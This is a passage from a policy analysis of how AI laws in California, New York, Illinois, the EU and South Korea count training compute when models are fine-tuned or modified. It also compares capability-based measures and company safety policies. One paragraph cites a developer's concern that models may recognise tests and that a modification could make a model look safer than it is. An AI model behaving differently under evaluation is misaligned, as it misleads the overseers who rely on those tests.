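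The rule about adding modifications also serves a sensible purpose under the own-compute reading. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later adds 2 × 10^25 has used 1.1 × 10^26 itself, so it can't avoid the law by calling the later operations fine-tuning. The phrase "the developer applies" fits this case well because the same company does both the original training and the modification.

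The law's wording fits longer chains badly. Suppose A trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, B adds 3 × 10^25 and C adds 2 × 10^25. The whole chain comes to 1.1 × 10^26, but if "the developer" means C, only A's original run and C's modification count, for a total of 8 × 10^25. Probably no one intended to count the first and last companies and skip the one between them. Anyone who prefers the inherited-total reading therefore has to take "the developer" to mean whichever company made each modification.

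### A start-up, a bank and a chain with no developer

Suppose a start-up uses 10^24 operations to fine-tune an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 to train. On the inherited-total reading, the new total is 2.01 × 10^26 and the start-up is a frontier developer. It would have to publish a short transparency report when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. On the own-compute reading, it has used 1% of the limit and has none of these duties.

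The question matters less for the start-up because a small company could have duties under the law and face no civil penalty for ignoring them. Nelson Mullins describes the civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, as applying to large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million.

On the inherited-total reading, a bank with revenue of $2 billion that did the same fine-tuning would be a large frontier developer, even though it had made only a half-percent change to a model that someone else built. It would have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of the model. *More on SB 53* cites an estimate that about 9,100 US companies have sales above $500 million, and predicts that customising a licensed model will become the usual way for large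 companies to use frontier AI.

The legislature probably did not mean to include them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written just before the final votes, calls the bill "very light-touch" and says it mainly targets developers that use an extraordinarily high amount of compute, which does not describe a bank that uses 10^24 operations.

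However, the own-compute reading leaves a serious gap when more than one company trains a model. If one company trains an open model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another trains it further with 9 × 10^25 more, the resulting model took 1.8 × 10^26 operations. It seems to meet the definition of a frontier model, but it has no frontier developer, so nobody has to publish a report on it or tell the state about an accident.

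The two readings give different answers over a wider range of totals when the last company did a smaller share of the training. Composer 2.5, at roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations, is below California's limit of 10^26 either way. If Cursor built a larger successor and again did 85% of the training itself, the readings would differ only for totals between 10^26 and about 1.18 × 10^26, the point at which Cursor's own part would also pass the limit. For a company that does 1% of the training, they differ for totals from 10^26 to 10^28.

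The question will also come up more often. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Any of these models released with open weights could have thousands of modifiers.

### Revenue and "substantially modified" versions

The $500 million test counts all of a company's revenue from the previous calendar year, including revenue unrelated to AI. It also counts the revenue of affiliates (companies under common control). The definition of a frontier developer has no similar provision for affiliates' compute. If two sister companies each use 6 × 10^25 operations on the same model, the law expressly adds their revenue but has no express rule for adding their operations.

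Opponents of the bill got its revenue limit raised from $100 million before it passed. *More on SB 53* objects to any such limit because a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer when it comes from a small company. That is right about the model's risk, but the exemption is only partial, since smaller frontier developers must still publish basic transparency reports and report incidents.

A frontier developer has to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The second trigger has no compute threshold. Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report, so each writes its own test. Smaller developers have the same reporting duty but don't need a framework, so they don't have to publish a test.

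The law also doesn't specify a baseline for deciding whether a modification is substantial. A developer that updates its model every few hours could compare each version with the previous one and never find a substantial modification. The law would also allow it to use a last-assessed baseline, comparing each version with the one in its latest transparency report. Nelson Mullins suggests that companies define "substantial modification" in an internal policy that mentions fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and structural changes, but doesn't suggest a baseline.

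### When someone else makes the modification

*More on SB 53* also points out that the law doesn't specify who must have made the substantial modification. If a stranger downloads an open model and alters it, the original developer might have to update its report or pay a fine, even though it may never hear of the change. The post proposed adding one sentence to exempt original developers from new duties when an unaffiliated third party modifies the model.

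The danger is smaller than the post suggests, because the duty arises when a frontier developer deploys a version, which means making the model available to others. A company that published its weights does not deploy a version that someone else later makes from them.

Fine-tuning services are a harder case. A customer supplies the data, and the model's developer trains the new version on its own computers and runs it for the customer, so the developer arguably deploys that version. If the data changes the model a great deal, the developer could owe a report on a product it did not design and may not have examined.

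Under an amendment to Illinois's SB 315, the company that originally trained a frontier model would not count as the frontier developer of a version made by an unaffiliated person. The person who made that version would count as its frontier developer if that person "meets the requirements of this definition" with respect to that version. This protects the original developer, but it does not settle whether the compute used to train the original model counts toward the modifier's total.

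### California's yearly review

The legislature expected the definitions to become outdated, so it required the Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department collected public comments until June 2026. In August, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, listed no report as filed.

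The department can only advise, and any change needs a new law. Earlier versions of the bill would have let the Attorney General use regulations to change which developers the law covered, but the legislature removed that power.

In its review, the department must consider whether developers can tell early, if possible before training, if the law will apply to them. It must also consider whether the test is simple, whether outsiders can check the result, and whether the definitions follow any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purpose.

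All three practical aims favour the own-compute reading, because a start-up knows its own compute in advance but may never learn the original developer's. However, the inherited total better indicates capability, and the department's first task is to keep the definitions in line with technical developments. The department could address both concerns by recommending that developers of large open models publish their training compute.

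The governor's advisers have given the question little attention. In November 2026 an expert panel recommended emergency shutdown powers, licensed auditors and faster incident reports, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The article's list of main recommendations includes disclosing how much compute companies use to automate AI development, but nothing on how to count training compute.

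### New York's clause on distilled models

New York began with a different approach. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered a model distilled from one of these if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. A rule on distillation needs a minimum size of this kind. At prices where 10^26 operations cost $100 million, $5 million would buy 5 × 10^24. The student model in the earlier example, at 2.6 × 10^23 operations, would have cost about $260,000, well below the minimum.

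The clause would have had much less effect than it appears to, because the Act's duties applied only to a "large developer". That meant a company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A company whose only such spending was $6 million to distill a competitor's model would have made a frontier model but would not have been a large developer, so it would have had no duties. The clause mainly affected large AI companies that distilled their own models. It also covered only one step of distillation, because the teacher model had to qualify through its own training, not through distillation.

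The same text did not address fine-tuning. "Compute cost" covered only the final training run, and the $100 million test depended on each company's own spending, so it was in effect an own-compute rule measured in dollars.

None of these provisions remain in the Act. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Governor Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment repealed and replaced the Act's entire text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that California's $500 million revenue test replaced the test based on compute spending.

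The new text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has no clause on distillation. Its definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer match California's almost word for word, so they allow the same two readings.

New York's law defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". California's SB 53 has nothing similar in its list of definitions, and this difference can affect the count. If two companies agree to train a model in turn, using 6 × 10^25 operations each, New York could treat them as one person that used 1.2 × 10^26. Strangers who build on each other's open models are not acting in concert, so their compute would stay separate under the own-compute reading.

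New York also lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services make rules for carrying out the Act. That office could state whose compute counts without waiting for the legislature, which California's Department of Technology cannot do.

The amendment also removed the 2025 rule that a company buying all the rights to a frontier model became its large developer. The new text defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model, so a company is no longer responsible for a model simply because it owns it. The Act still requires a large developer to renew its disclosure statement when a model's ownership changes.

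Illinois has since joined California and New York in regulating frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, that it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and that it is the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the law's thresholds as materially identical to those in the other two states, so the choice between the two readings matters in Illinois too.

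### A federal bill that leans towards the inherited total

In July 2026, members of both parties introduced a federal bill that would replace these state rules. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the limit of 10^26 and, like the state laws, counts the original run together with later modifications. But it drops the words about what the person has used, or intends to use, and defines a developer as an entity that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the limit.

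Those words are the best argument for the own-compute reading of SB 53. Without them, it is easier to conclude that the start-up has trained a frontier model with a total of 2.01 × 10^26 operations. The start-up could still argue that its own training used only 10^24 operations, so the bill doesn't fully remove the ambiguity.

The stakes for the start-up would be much higher than in California. The bill's basic duties and its penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply to every frontier developer, regardless of revenue, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. Only companies that meet both a revenue test and an AI spending test face audits and further duties. If Congress wants to spare small modifiers, it needs to restore the own-compute condition or set a minimum size for modifications.

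Read literally, the bill might also leave out continued pre-training, one of the largest kinds of modification by compute. The bill's total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any "other substantial modification". It defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as adding a feature or releasing the model's weights, which takes no training compute. Continued pre-training is not a change in deployment, and a developer could argue that it isn't fine-tuning either. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to issue criteria for "substantial modification", but it would be simpler for Congress to use a different term in the compute definition.

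Under the bill, the Commerce Department could raise the 10^26 limit but not lower it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary that mostly welcomes the bill, recommends letting the department lower the limit but not raise it. That makes more sense while better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability.

The bill is far from becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that its sponsor hoped for a hearing in November. Crowell mentions a separate federal executive order that sets up a voluntary scheme for frontier models. The order has no compute figure and leaves the director of the National Security Agency to set the level.

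### Export controls and South Korea

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule with the same threshold. It restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations and exempted models with published weights. The department rescinded the rule in May 2025, just before most companies would have had to comply.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on businesses whose AI systems reach a level of cumulative training compute set by government decree. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, alongside other criteria. The Act applies this threshold to the system and doesn't specify who must have used the compute, so its wording is consistent with counting all the compute used to train the system, regardless of who used it. The start-up's model would meet the compute criterion but might not meet the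 others.

### The laws by baseline

No law covered here measures compute against a model's previous version or its last assessed version. The table shows each law's closest baseline rule and how it would treat the start-up that adds 10^24 operations to an open model trained with 2 × 10^26.

| Law | Status | Closest baseline rule | Result for the start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | Revoked | Unclear: initial run only, or cumulative total | Unclear |
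| California SB 1047 | Vetoed | Own compute, with a fixed allowance of 3 × 10^25 for modifying a covered model | Not a developer |
| California SB 53 | In force | Own compute on the better reading, otherwise cumulative total | No duties, or basic duties |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 text | Replaced | Own compute, measured in dollars | No duties |
| New York RAISE Act, 2026 text | From January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
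| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| US FRONTIER Act | Bill | Cumulative total on the better reading | Probably basic duties |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force | Cumulative total | Meets the compute criterion |
| EU AI Act, with the Commission's guidelines | In force | Cumulative total for the original provider, single modification against the original for others | Not a provider |

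## Measuring the change in capability instead of compute

Nearly all the rules so far count what goes into a model. A regulator could instead test a model before and after a modification and measure how much its abilities have changed. The two methods can give very different results. Quantisation, for example, stores a model's weights with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. It takes almost no compute, so it barely changes a compute count, but the model will probably get worse. A developer could also use half the original compute to train a model further on data much like what it had already seen, exceed the EU's one-third threshold and end up with nearly the same model.

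Pacchiardi and colleagues stress that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them, so the same amount of compute can remove far more than it can add. The compute needed also depends on the training method. Low-rank adaptation, a popular form of fine-tuning, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, which takes less compute than adjusting every weight. A compute percentage that suits one method may therefore be wrong for the other.

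### The capability profile

Pacchiardi and colleagues looked to behaviour to decide when an altered general-purpose model should count as a new one under the AI Act. Under this approach, compute matters only as far as it predicts behaviour. A developer could test the original and altered models directly, or predict the test results from a quantity that is easier to measure, such as compute, cost or the amount of data.

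For direct tests, they prefer a capability profile, which scores a model on each of four broad cognitive abilities. Each score is based on how often the model succeeds at each level of difficulty, so it describes a level of ability rather than a percentage on one exam. A companion study proposes the same tests for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, so a developer could use one set of results for that decision and for measuring the change in capability.

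The distance between two profiles is the sum of the absolute differences between their scores:

d₁ = Σ |original − altered|

If the original scores 3.0, 4.0, 2.5 and 3.5, and the altered model scores 3.4, 4.0, 2.3 and 3.5, the distance is 0.4 + 0 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.6. (These scores are invented.)

Pacchiardi and colleagues chose this measure because distances add up along a chain of modifications, as long as no later change reverses an earlier one. Suppose a developer raises one ability by 0.6 and later another by 0.6. The distance from the original is 1.2, the sum of the two steps. The ordinary straight-line distance would be 0.85. A measure that takes the largest change in any single ability would give 0.6, the same as after the first modification alone.

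Because of the absolute values, a loss of 0.6 counts as much as a gain of 0.6. That is reasonable for deciding whether the old documentation still describes the model, since either change would make it out of date. It is less suitable for deciding whether the model has become more dangerous, because a regulator would then need to know which scores rose.

Broad scores can also miss narrow changes. Training that made a model expert in one dangerous laboratory technique might hardly affect its four general abilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept this because they think a general-purpose model should count as new only when its behaviour changes across many tasks. They also note that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risks, can change while its abilities stay the same. They suggest adding a profile of those tendencies but leave the details to later work. Without such a profile, the distance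 could be close to zero for a model that had lost its safety training.

### Comparing individual answers

The alternative is to compare the two models' answers question by question. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a measure called Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA), which other researchers developed for multiple-choice tests:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) ÷ (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the average probability that the two models would pick the same option. To calculate it for one question, a tester multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the results. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach by chance:

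c_exp = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × average of 1 ÷ (number of options − 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answers. CAPA is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance and −1 for perfect disagreement. A modified model would count as new if its agreement with the original fell below a threshold.

CAPA and the capability profile can conflict in both directions. Suppose the original and modified models take a test of 100 questions with four options each, and each model puts all its probability on one option per question. The original gets the first 75 right and the modified model gets the last 75 right. Both score 75%, and if the difficulty is spread evenly, their profiles are identical. But they give the same answer on only 50 questions. Chance agreement is 0.75² + 0.25² ÷ 3 = 0.583, so CAPA is (0.5 − 0.583) ÷ (1 −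 0.583) = −0.2. By this measure, the modified model resembles the original less than an unrelated model would.

Now suppose the original gets 80 questions right and the modified model gets the same 80 right plus ten harder ones. Both give the same wrong answers to the last ten. They agree on 90 questions, and CAPA is about 0.63. The modified model is more capable, and its profile could change a lot if those ten questions made up a whole level of difficulty. Yet by CAPA it is much closer to the original than the model whose score didn't change.

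When a model is uncertain, its CAPA score against an exact copy of itself can be zero. For example, if a model gives 70% to the right answer and 10% to each of three wrong ones on every question, c_obs is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52 and c_exp is also 0.52, so the score is zero. A fixed threshold, which Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest, could therefore label an unmodified model as new. Regulators could avoid this by scoring the original against itself and measuring how far the modified model's score against the original falls below that.

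CAPA also depends heavily on which questions the testers choose. That makes it useful for checking one subject, such as chemistry, but using it to test everything a general-purpose model can do would take an enormous number of questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore favour the profile.

They set no threshold for either measure. They regard the choice as a matter of policy and want experiments to inform it. Researchers would apply one modification method at different strengths to several models and measure how far the profiles move. Their example is to reduce the precision of the weights in GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B to 8, 6 and 4 bits. If the strength of a modification reliably predicted how far a profile moves, a regulator could convert a limit on capability change into a limit on modification strength, which is easier to measure.

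This would give compute thresholds the evidence that the one-third rule lacks. But the example models are very small by current standards, so the experiments would need to include much larger ones before a regulator relied on the results. Pacchiardi and colleagues would start with the few methods that produce most modified models, including low-rank adaptation, distillation and quantisation.

### Two chains with a threshold of 1.0

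Suppose a regulator sets the threshold for a new assessment at a distance of 1.0, and a developer's original model has already been assessed. The developer then modifies the model three times, each time moving its profile by 0.6 in the same direction. No single step reaches the threshold, but the last model is 1.8 away from the original. If the developer instead raises an ability by 0.6 and then loses the gain, the two steps sum to 1.2, but the distance from the original is zero.

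| Rule | Three steps of 0.6 in one direction | A gain of 0.6, then reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the previous version | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6: no assessment | 0.6, 0.6: no assessment |
| Distance from the original | 0.6, 1.2, 1.8: assess the second and third | 0.6, 0: no assessment |
| Distance from the last assessed version | 0.6, 1.2, 0.6: assess the second | 0.6, 0: no assessment |
| Sum of all the steps | 0.6, 1.2, 1.8: assess the second and third | 0.6, 1.2: assess the second |

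As with compute, the previous-version baseline never detects gradual change. The original-model baseline would require an assessment of every version from the second onwards, including versions that barely differed from one already assessed. The last-assessed baseline would require an assessment at every second step.

In the reversed chain, only a rule that sums the steps requires an assessment, even though the model's profile is back where it started. Cumulative compute has the same fault. Direct comparison avoids it, but a distance of zero means only that the scores match. Two models with the same scores may answer quite differently, as the 75% example shows.

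Measuring change from the last-assessed model can lead to a repeat assessment when a developer reverses a larger change. If the developer raises an ability by 1.2, the modified model needs an assessment and becomes the new baseline. Reversing the gain then puts the model 1.2 away from that baseline, so it needs another assessment even though its profile matches the original's. Comparing each version with every assessed model, instead of only the latest, would avoid the repeat.

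### Company policies

Large AI companies used a mixture of compute and capability to decide when a model needed fresh safety tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) is the clearest example of a last-assessed baseline. The company first ran a brief check to see whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had gone through a comprehensive assessment. If it was not, no further testing was necessary. A model met the description in either of two ways:

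- its results on automated tests in risky subjects had improved by as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute
- six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up.

Effective compute adjusts training compute for better algorithms. If a developer doubles its compute and makes its training twice as efficient, effective compute grows fourfold. Although effective compute is expressed as an amount of compute, it measures how much a model has improved. Under Anthropic's definition, a K-fold increase means that a pre-trained model has improved as much as it would have if the developer had trained the baseline model with K times the compute.

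Because the baseline was the last assessed model, two threefold increases would have counted as a ninefold one and required an assessment.

Anthropic set the six-month limit because it had no good way to measure what fine-tuning added. For a product that changes as often as Cursor's Composer, that limit would allow about 875 versions between assessments. But a time limit still applies to gains that a developer doesn't know how to measure.

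If an assessment found a model just below a dangerous level of capability, the officer responsible for the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. Testers were also supposed to leave a safety margin in case someone stole the model or modified it through Anthropic's fine-tuning service in the following months. The company admitted that this margin was very hard to estimate.

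Anthropic had already found such a schedule hard to keep. The policy originally allowed only three months of fine-tuning between assessments. In a review of its first year, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish a promised sixfold safety buffer, because it could not confidently predict with its methods what a model with more compute could do.

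Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has no effective-compute trigger for testing. Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model it uses only internally, a significant increase in certain risks triggers the analysis, which is due within 30 days of Anthropic recognising the increase.

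Comparing a new model with all the analysed ones removes the need for a repeat assessment after a reversal. However, the policy doesn't define "significantly" with a number, so outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic has missed a trigger. The fourfold figure was also hard for them to check because Anthropic measured it with its own tests. The schedule for the regular reports is easier to enforce because anyone can see whether a report has appeared.

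OpenAI and Google DeepMind also started with fixed multiples of effective compute. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The threefold gap between these multiples suggests that nobody had strong evidence for any particular figure.

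Both companies dropped these multiples in 2025. Google DeepMind instead planned to test its most powerful models regularly, along with any that might show an exceptional jump in capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers new or updated deployments if they could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards don't address. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the document for including almost nothing about the tests. This is a serious gap for a capability baseline because the measured capability depends on which tests the company runs.

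In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework depends on the compute thresholds in those laws, unlike the older *Preparedness Framework*, which remains the foundation of OpenAI's own approach. An updated model could therefore fall under the new framework because of its training compute and under the older one because of what it can do.

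### Reference models in the EU Code of Practice

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers providers of models with systemic risk a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A provider can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, it doesn't have to bring in independent outside testers. The comparison has three conditions, which apply to each risk separately:

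- The provider foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick, up-to-date tests, apart from a negligible margin.
- The provider knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would increase the risk.

This test is better for assessing safety than the distance between two profiles because it measures only increases in risk. A model that had become much worse at general reasoning could be far from its reference model and still be similarly safe. The condition on tendencies and safeguards also covers a model that has lost its safety training but whose abilities haven't changed.

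The reference model doesn't have to be the previous version or the original. It must normally have gone through the full risk assessment itself, which makes it harder for small increases to build up through a series of lightly checked models. A model released before the Code can also qualify, but it is a weaker baseline. The provider must know the reference model well, so a company that builds on someone else's model may struggle to use that model as a reference.

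Under the Code, a provider also has to update its report on a model's risks when there are reasonable grounds to believe that the argument for accepting those risks no longer holds. Further training, new tools or more computation per answer could provide such grounds if they materially change what the model can do. A serious incident could also provide them, as could a better test that casts doubt on the earlier results. If the provider makes the change deliberately, it has to finish updating the report before releasing the changed model.

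For its most capable models, a provider must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as for a model that hasn't changed. This calendar limit backs up a trigger that depends on judgement, as in Anthropic's policy. None of these triggers requires a minimum amount of training compute, so a modification that uses little compute can require an update while one that uses much more may not.

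### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

The AI Act already has a last-assessed baseline for high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or serve as medical devices. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements. A change made after release is a "substantial modification" if it was not foreseen in the assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the purpose the system was assessed for. The modified system then needs a new assessment, and if someone other than the original provider made the change, they become its provider. The requirements for high-risk systems will not apply until late 2027 or 2028.

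The baseline therefore includes changes that the provider planned for. A system that keeps learning in use can change without a new assessment, as long as it stays within limits the provider set in advance. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that this gives providers a strategic choice, because a broad initial assessment takes more work but leaves more room for later updates.

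New assessments can be narrower than the first. EU guidance on product rules, from which the AI Act borrows the idea of substantial modification, doesn't require a company to repeat tests on aspects that a change doesn't affect. This partly addresses the worry that reassessment would burden firms that make small changes.

CERRE gives examples where the line is hard to draw. A personnel department might retrain a hiring tool every year on the latest applications, which could slightly change its accuracy for different groups. The department might alter the scoring weights through the supplier's own settings, which changes who gets an interview without any new code or training. Or the supplier might replace the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer one. A compute count would miss the change of settings. It would also be of little use in assessing the replacement, because the compute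 used to train the newer model doesn't show how the hiring tool's decisions will change.

Comparing a system with its own baseline may not be enough, as one of the medical examples shows. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and a second system that uses this estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms after the operation. The first system's provider recalibrates it on newer patients, as its assessed plan allows. The alarm system may then perform worse, although nobody has modified it, because the scores it receives have a different meaning. Each system would pass a comparison with its own last assessment, so only a test of the two together would find the problem.

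CERRE recommends that the AI Office publish lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, modeled on EU guidance for medical devices, which combines examples of software changes with a decision flowchart. Lists are easier to apply than a distance between profiles, but they classify updates one at a time. CERRE therefore suggests periodic checks, as a possible backstop, of whether a series of minor updates has together become substantial. These checks would aggregate changes since the last assessment by risk instead of compute. CERRE cautions that their benefits must be weighed against the extra work.

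General-purpose systems usually have no single intended purpose or initial conformity assessment for this approach to use as a baseline. For models with systemic risk, a risk report under the Code of Practice could serve as the baseline instead. A model whose training compute is below the threshold, such as Kimi K2.5, may have no such report, so its modifiers would first have to assess the original model themselves.

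### Noise, saturation and late results

Even an unmodified model can get different scores on repeated tests because its answers vary. This especially affects a distance based on absolute differences, because the errors can't cancel out. Suppose the random error in each of the four differences has a standard deviation of 0.1. Testing the same model twice would then give a distance of about 0.3 on average, nearly a third of the way to a threshold of 1.0.

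Testers can reduce the noise by asking more questions and repeating the tests. Regulators can also set the threshold well above the distance testers measure when they compare a model with itself. The choice of baseline matters even more. If a developer compared each of 1,750 versions made in a year with the one before and summed the distances, noise alone would add up to about 560. Comparing the last version directly with an assessed model would keep the error at about 0.3, however many versions lay between them.

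Results also depend on how hard testers try to bring out a model's abilities. Anthropic acknowledged that some of its early tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. If testers use those techniques only after a modification, they may credit the modification with an improvement that came from better testing. They therefore need to keep a copy of the baseline model and test it in the same way as the modified one.

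A saved copy also helps when tests become saturated. If both models answer almost every question correctly, the measured distance between them is close to zero even if one is much more capable. Testers can add harder questions, but the comparison is fair only if they run those questions on the baseline model too. The capability profile makes this easier because it rates questions on a scale of difficulty that can be extended with harder ones. That works only if the ratings predict what models find difficult. The profile is also of limited help near a dangerous threshold, where the question is often whether a model can do a whole job. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the company concluded that the model had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective.

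The most serious objection is that developers can estimate compute before training but can't test capability until training has taken place. This matters less for modifications than for original models, because the developer can test the starting model before modifying it and test saved copies during a long training run. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic planned to check models during training whenever it lacked the security that an existing model required. If a new model became as capable as the existing one during pre-training, the company would pause training until the security was in place.

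Tests during training still don't reliably show what the next stage will add. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes. A modification that made a model better at recognising tests could make it look safer than it is. Counting compute avoids that problem because the total doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

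Testing also takes a lot of time and money. Anthropic aimed to finish a comprehensive assessment in about a month, which is realistic for a large company but not for a small firm that spends an afternoon fine-tuning an open model. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect direct comparison to be moderately burdensome unless experiments produce reliable substitutes. Researchers could measure the usual effects of a common method, such as low-rank adaptation, once and publish the results. A small firm could then look up the expected change for its method and amount of training, and would need to run the full tests only if that change was large.

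## Whether training can be split to stay under a limit

The way a developer organises training may change the compute count, because some rules count one run, one company or one data centre at a time. It doesn't change the result of a capability test. "Splitting" can mean four things, some of which leave the count unchanged.

### Four ways to divide the same training

The chain of companies A to D used 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP in total, which is over the EU's limit of 10^25. Developers could divide that amount of training in these ways:

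- **In time:** one company trains an original model with 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP, then trains it further on three later occasions with 1.8 × 10^24 each.
- **Among companies:** four separate companies do the same four pieces of training.
- **Among models:** one company trains the original, makes three copies, trains each copy on different data with 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and merges the results.
- **Among places:** one company does a single run on chips in four data centres, each of which performs 2.85 × 10^24 operations.

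The table compares each way of splitting the work with doing it all at once. "Harder to see" means the count stays the same, but someone has to collect figures from several places to calculate it.

| Rule | In time | Among companies | Among models | Among places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative total | Neither | Harder to see | Neither | Harder to see |
| Aggregated modifications ÷ original | Neither | Harder to see | Neither | Harder to see |
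| Single modification ÷ original | Lowers the count | Lowers the count | Lowers the count | Harder to see |
| Single modification ÷ previous version | Lowers the count | Lowers the count | Lowers the count | Harder to see |
| Modifications since the last assessment | Neither | Harder to see | Neither | Harder to see |
| Own compute | Neither | Lowers the count | Neither | Harder to see |

Rules that count one modification at a time fail in three of the four cases. The later training would exceed the one-third trigger if it were done all at once, because it uses 90% of the original's compute. If it is split into three pieces, each uses at most 30% and stays below the trigger. The own-compute rule fails only when several companies share the work, because the largest contribution is then A's 6.0 × 10^24.

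The entries for merged models assume a rule that counts every training run behind the merged weights once. If the rule counted only the largest of several separately trained models, as Erben and colleagues suggest for some combinations, dividing the training among them would lower the counted total. Merging also has a technical drawback. *Less is More* (2025) reports that long fine-tuning makes specialised models better at their own tasks but can make the merged model much worse. The merged models still handled easy examples correctly but failed on most of the harder ones.

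Splitting a training run across data centres never lowers the model's total compute, and the developer still has all the logs. Splitting matters only under rules that apply to each data centre separately.

### Training an old model further instead of building a new one

In Pistillo and Villalobos's main scenario, a developer splits training over time. Its Model A took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and a better Model B would take 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch. Training B would exceed a 10^25 FLOP limit and subject the developer to duties. The developer instead trains A on general data with another 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the limit on its own.

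Splitting training to stay under a limit works only if the rule doesn't add the later run's compute to the earlier run's, further training costs little more than a fresh run, and the developer gains more from avoiding the rule than it loses.

Both the European Commission and California's SB 53 now add later runs to the total, at least when one developer does all the training. But a different company could still take Model A past 10^25 FLOP without meeting the EU's one-third criterion.

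### What continued training loses

A developer can save a training run and resume it later with the same data and settings without losing anything, because the chips perform the same operations in the same order. Losses arise when the developer changes a finished model's data, size or training settings.

Developers already fine-tuned existing models routinely in 2023, but Epoch AI's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (2023) found that using an old model to build its successor would bring only a modest benefit. It modelled a developer that builds a new model every year and reuses the last one. It measured the benefit as A ÷ C, the compute needed from scratch divided by the compute actually used. In the version where the old model serves as a teacher:

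Aₙ = Cₙ + α × Aₙ₋₁

Here α is the share of the earlier compute that carries over. If budgets grow by a factor of r each year, the benefit A ÷ C approaches r ÷ (r − α). Budgets were then growing 4.2-fold a year, so even perfect reuse (α = 1) would have made A only 1.3 times the new compute, because each budget was much larger than all the earlier ones combined.

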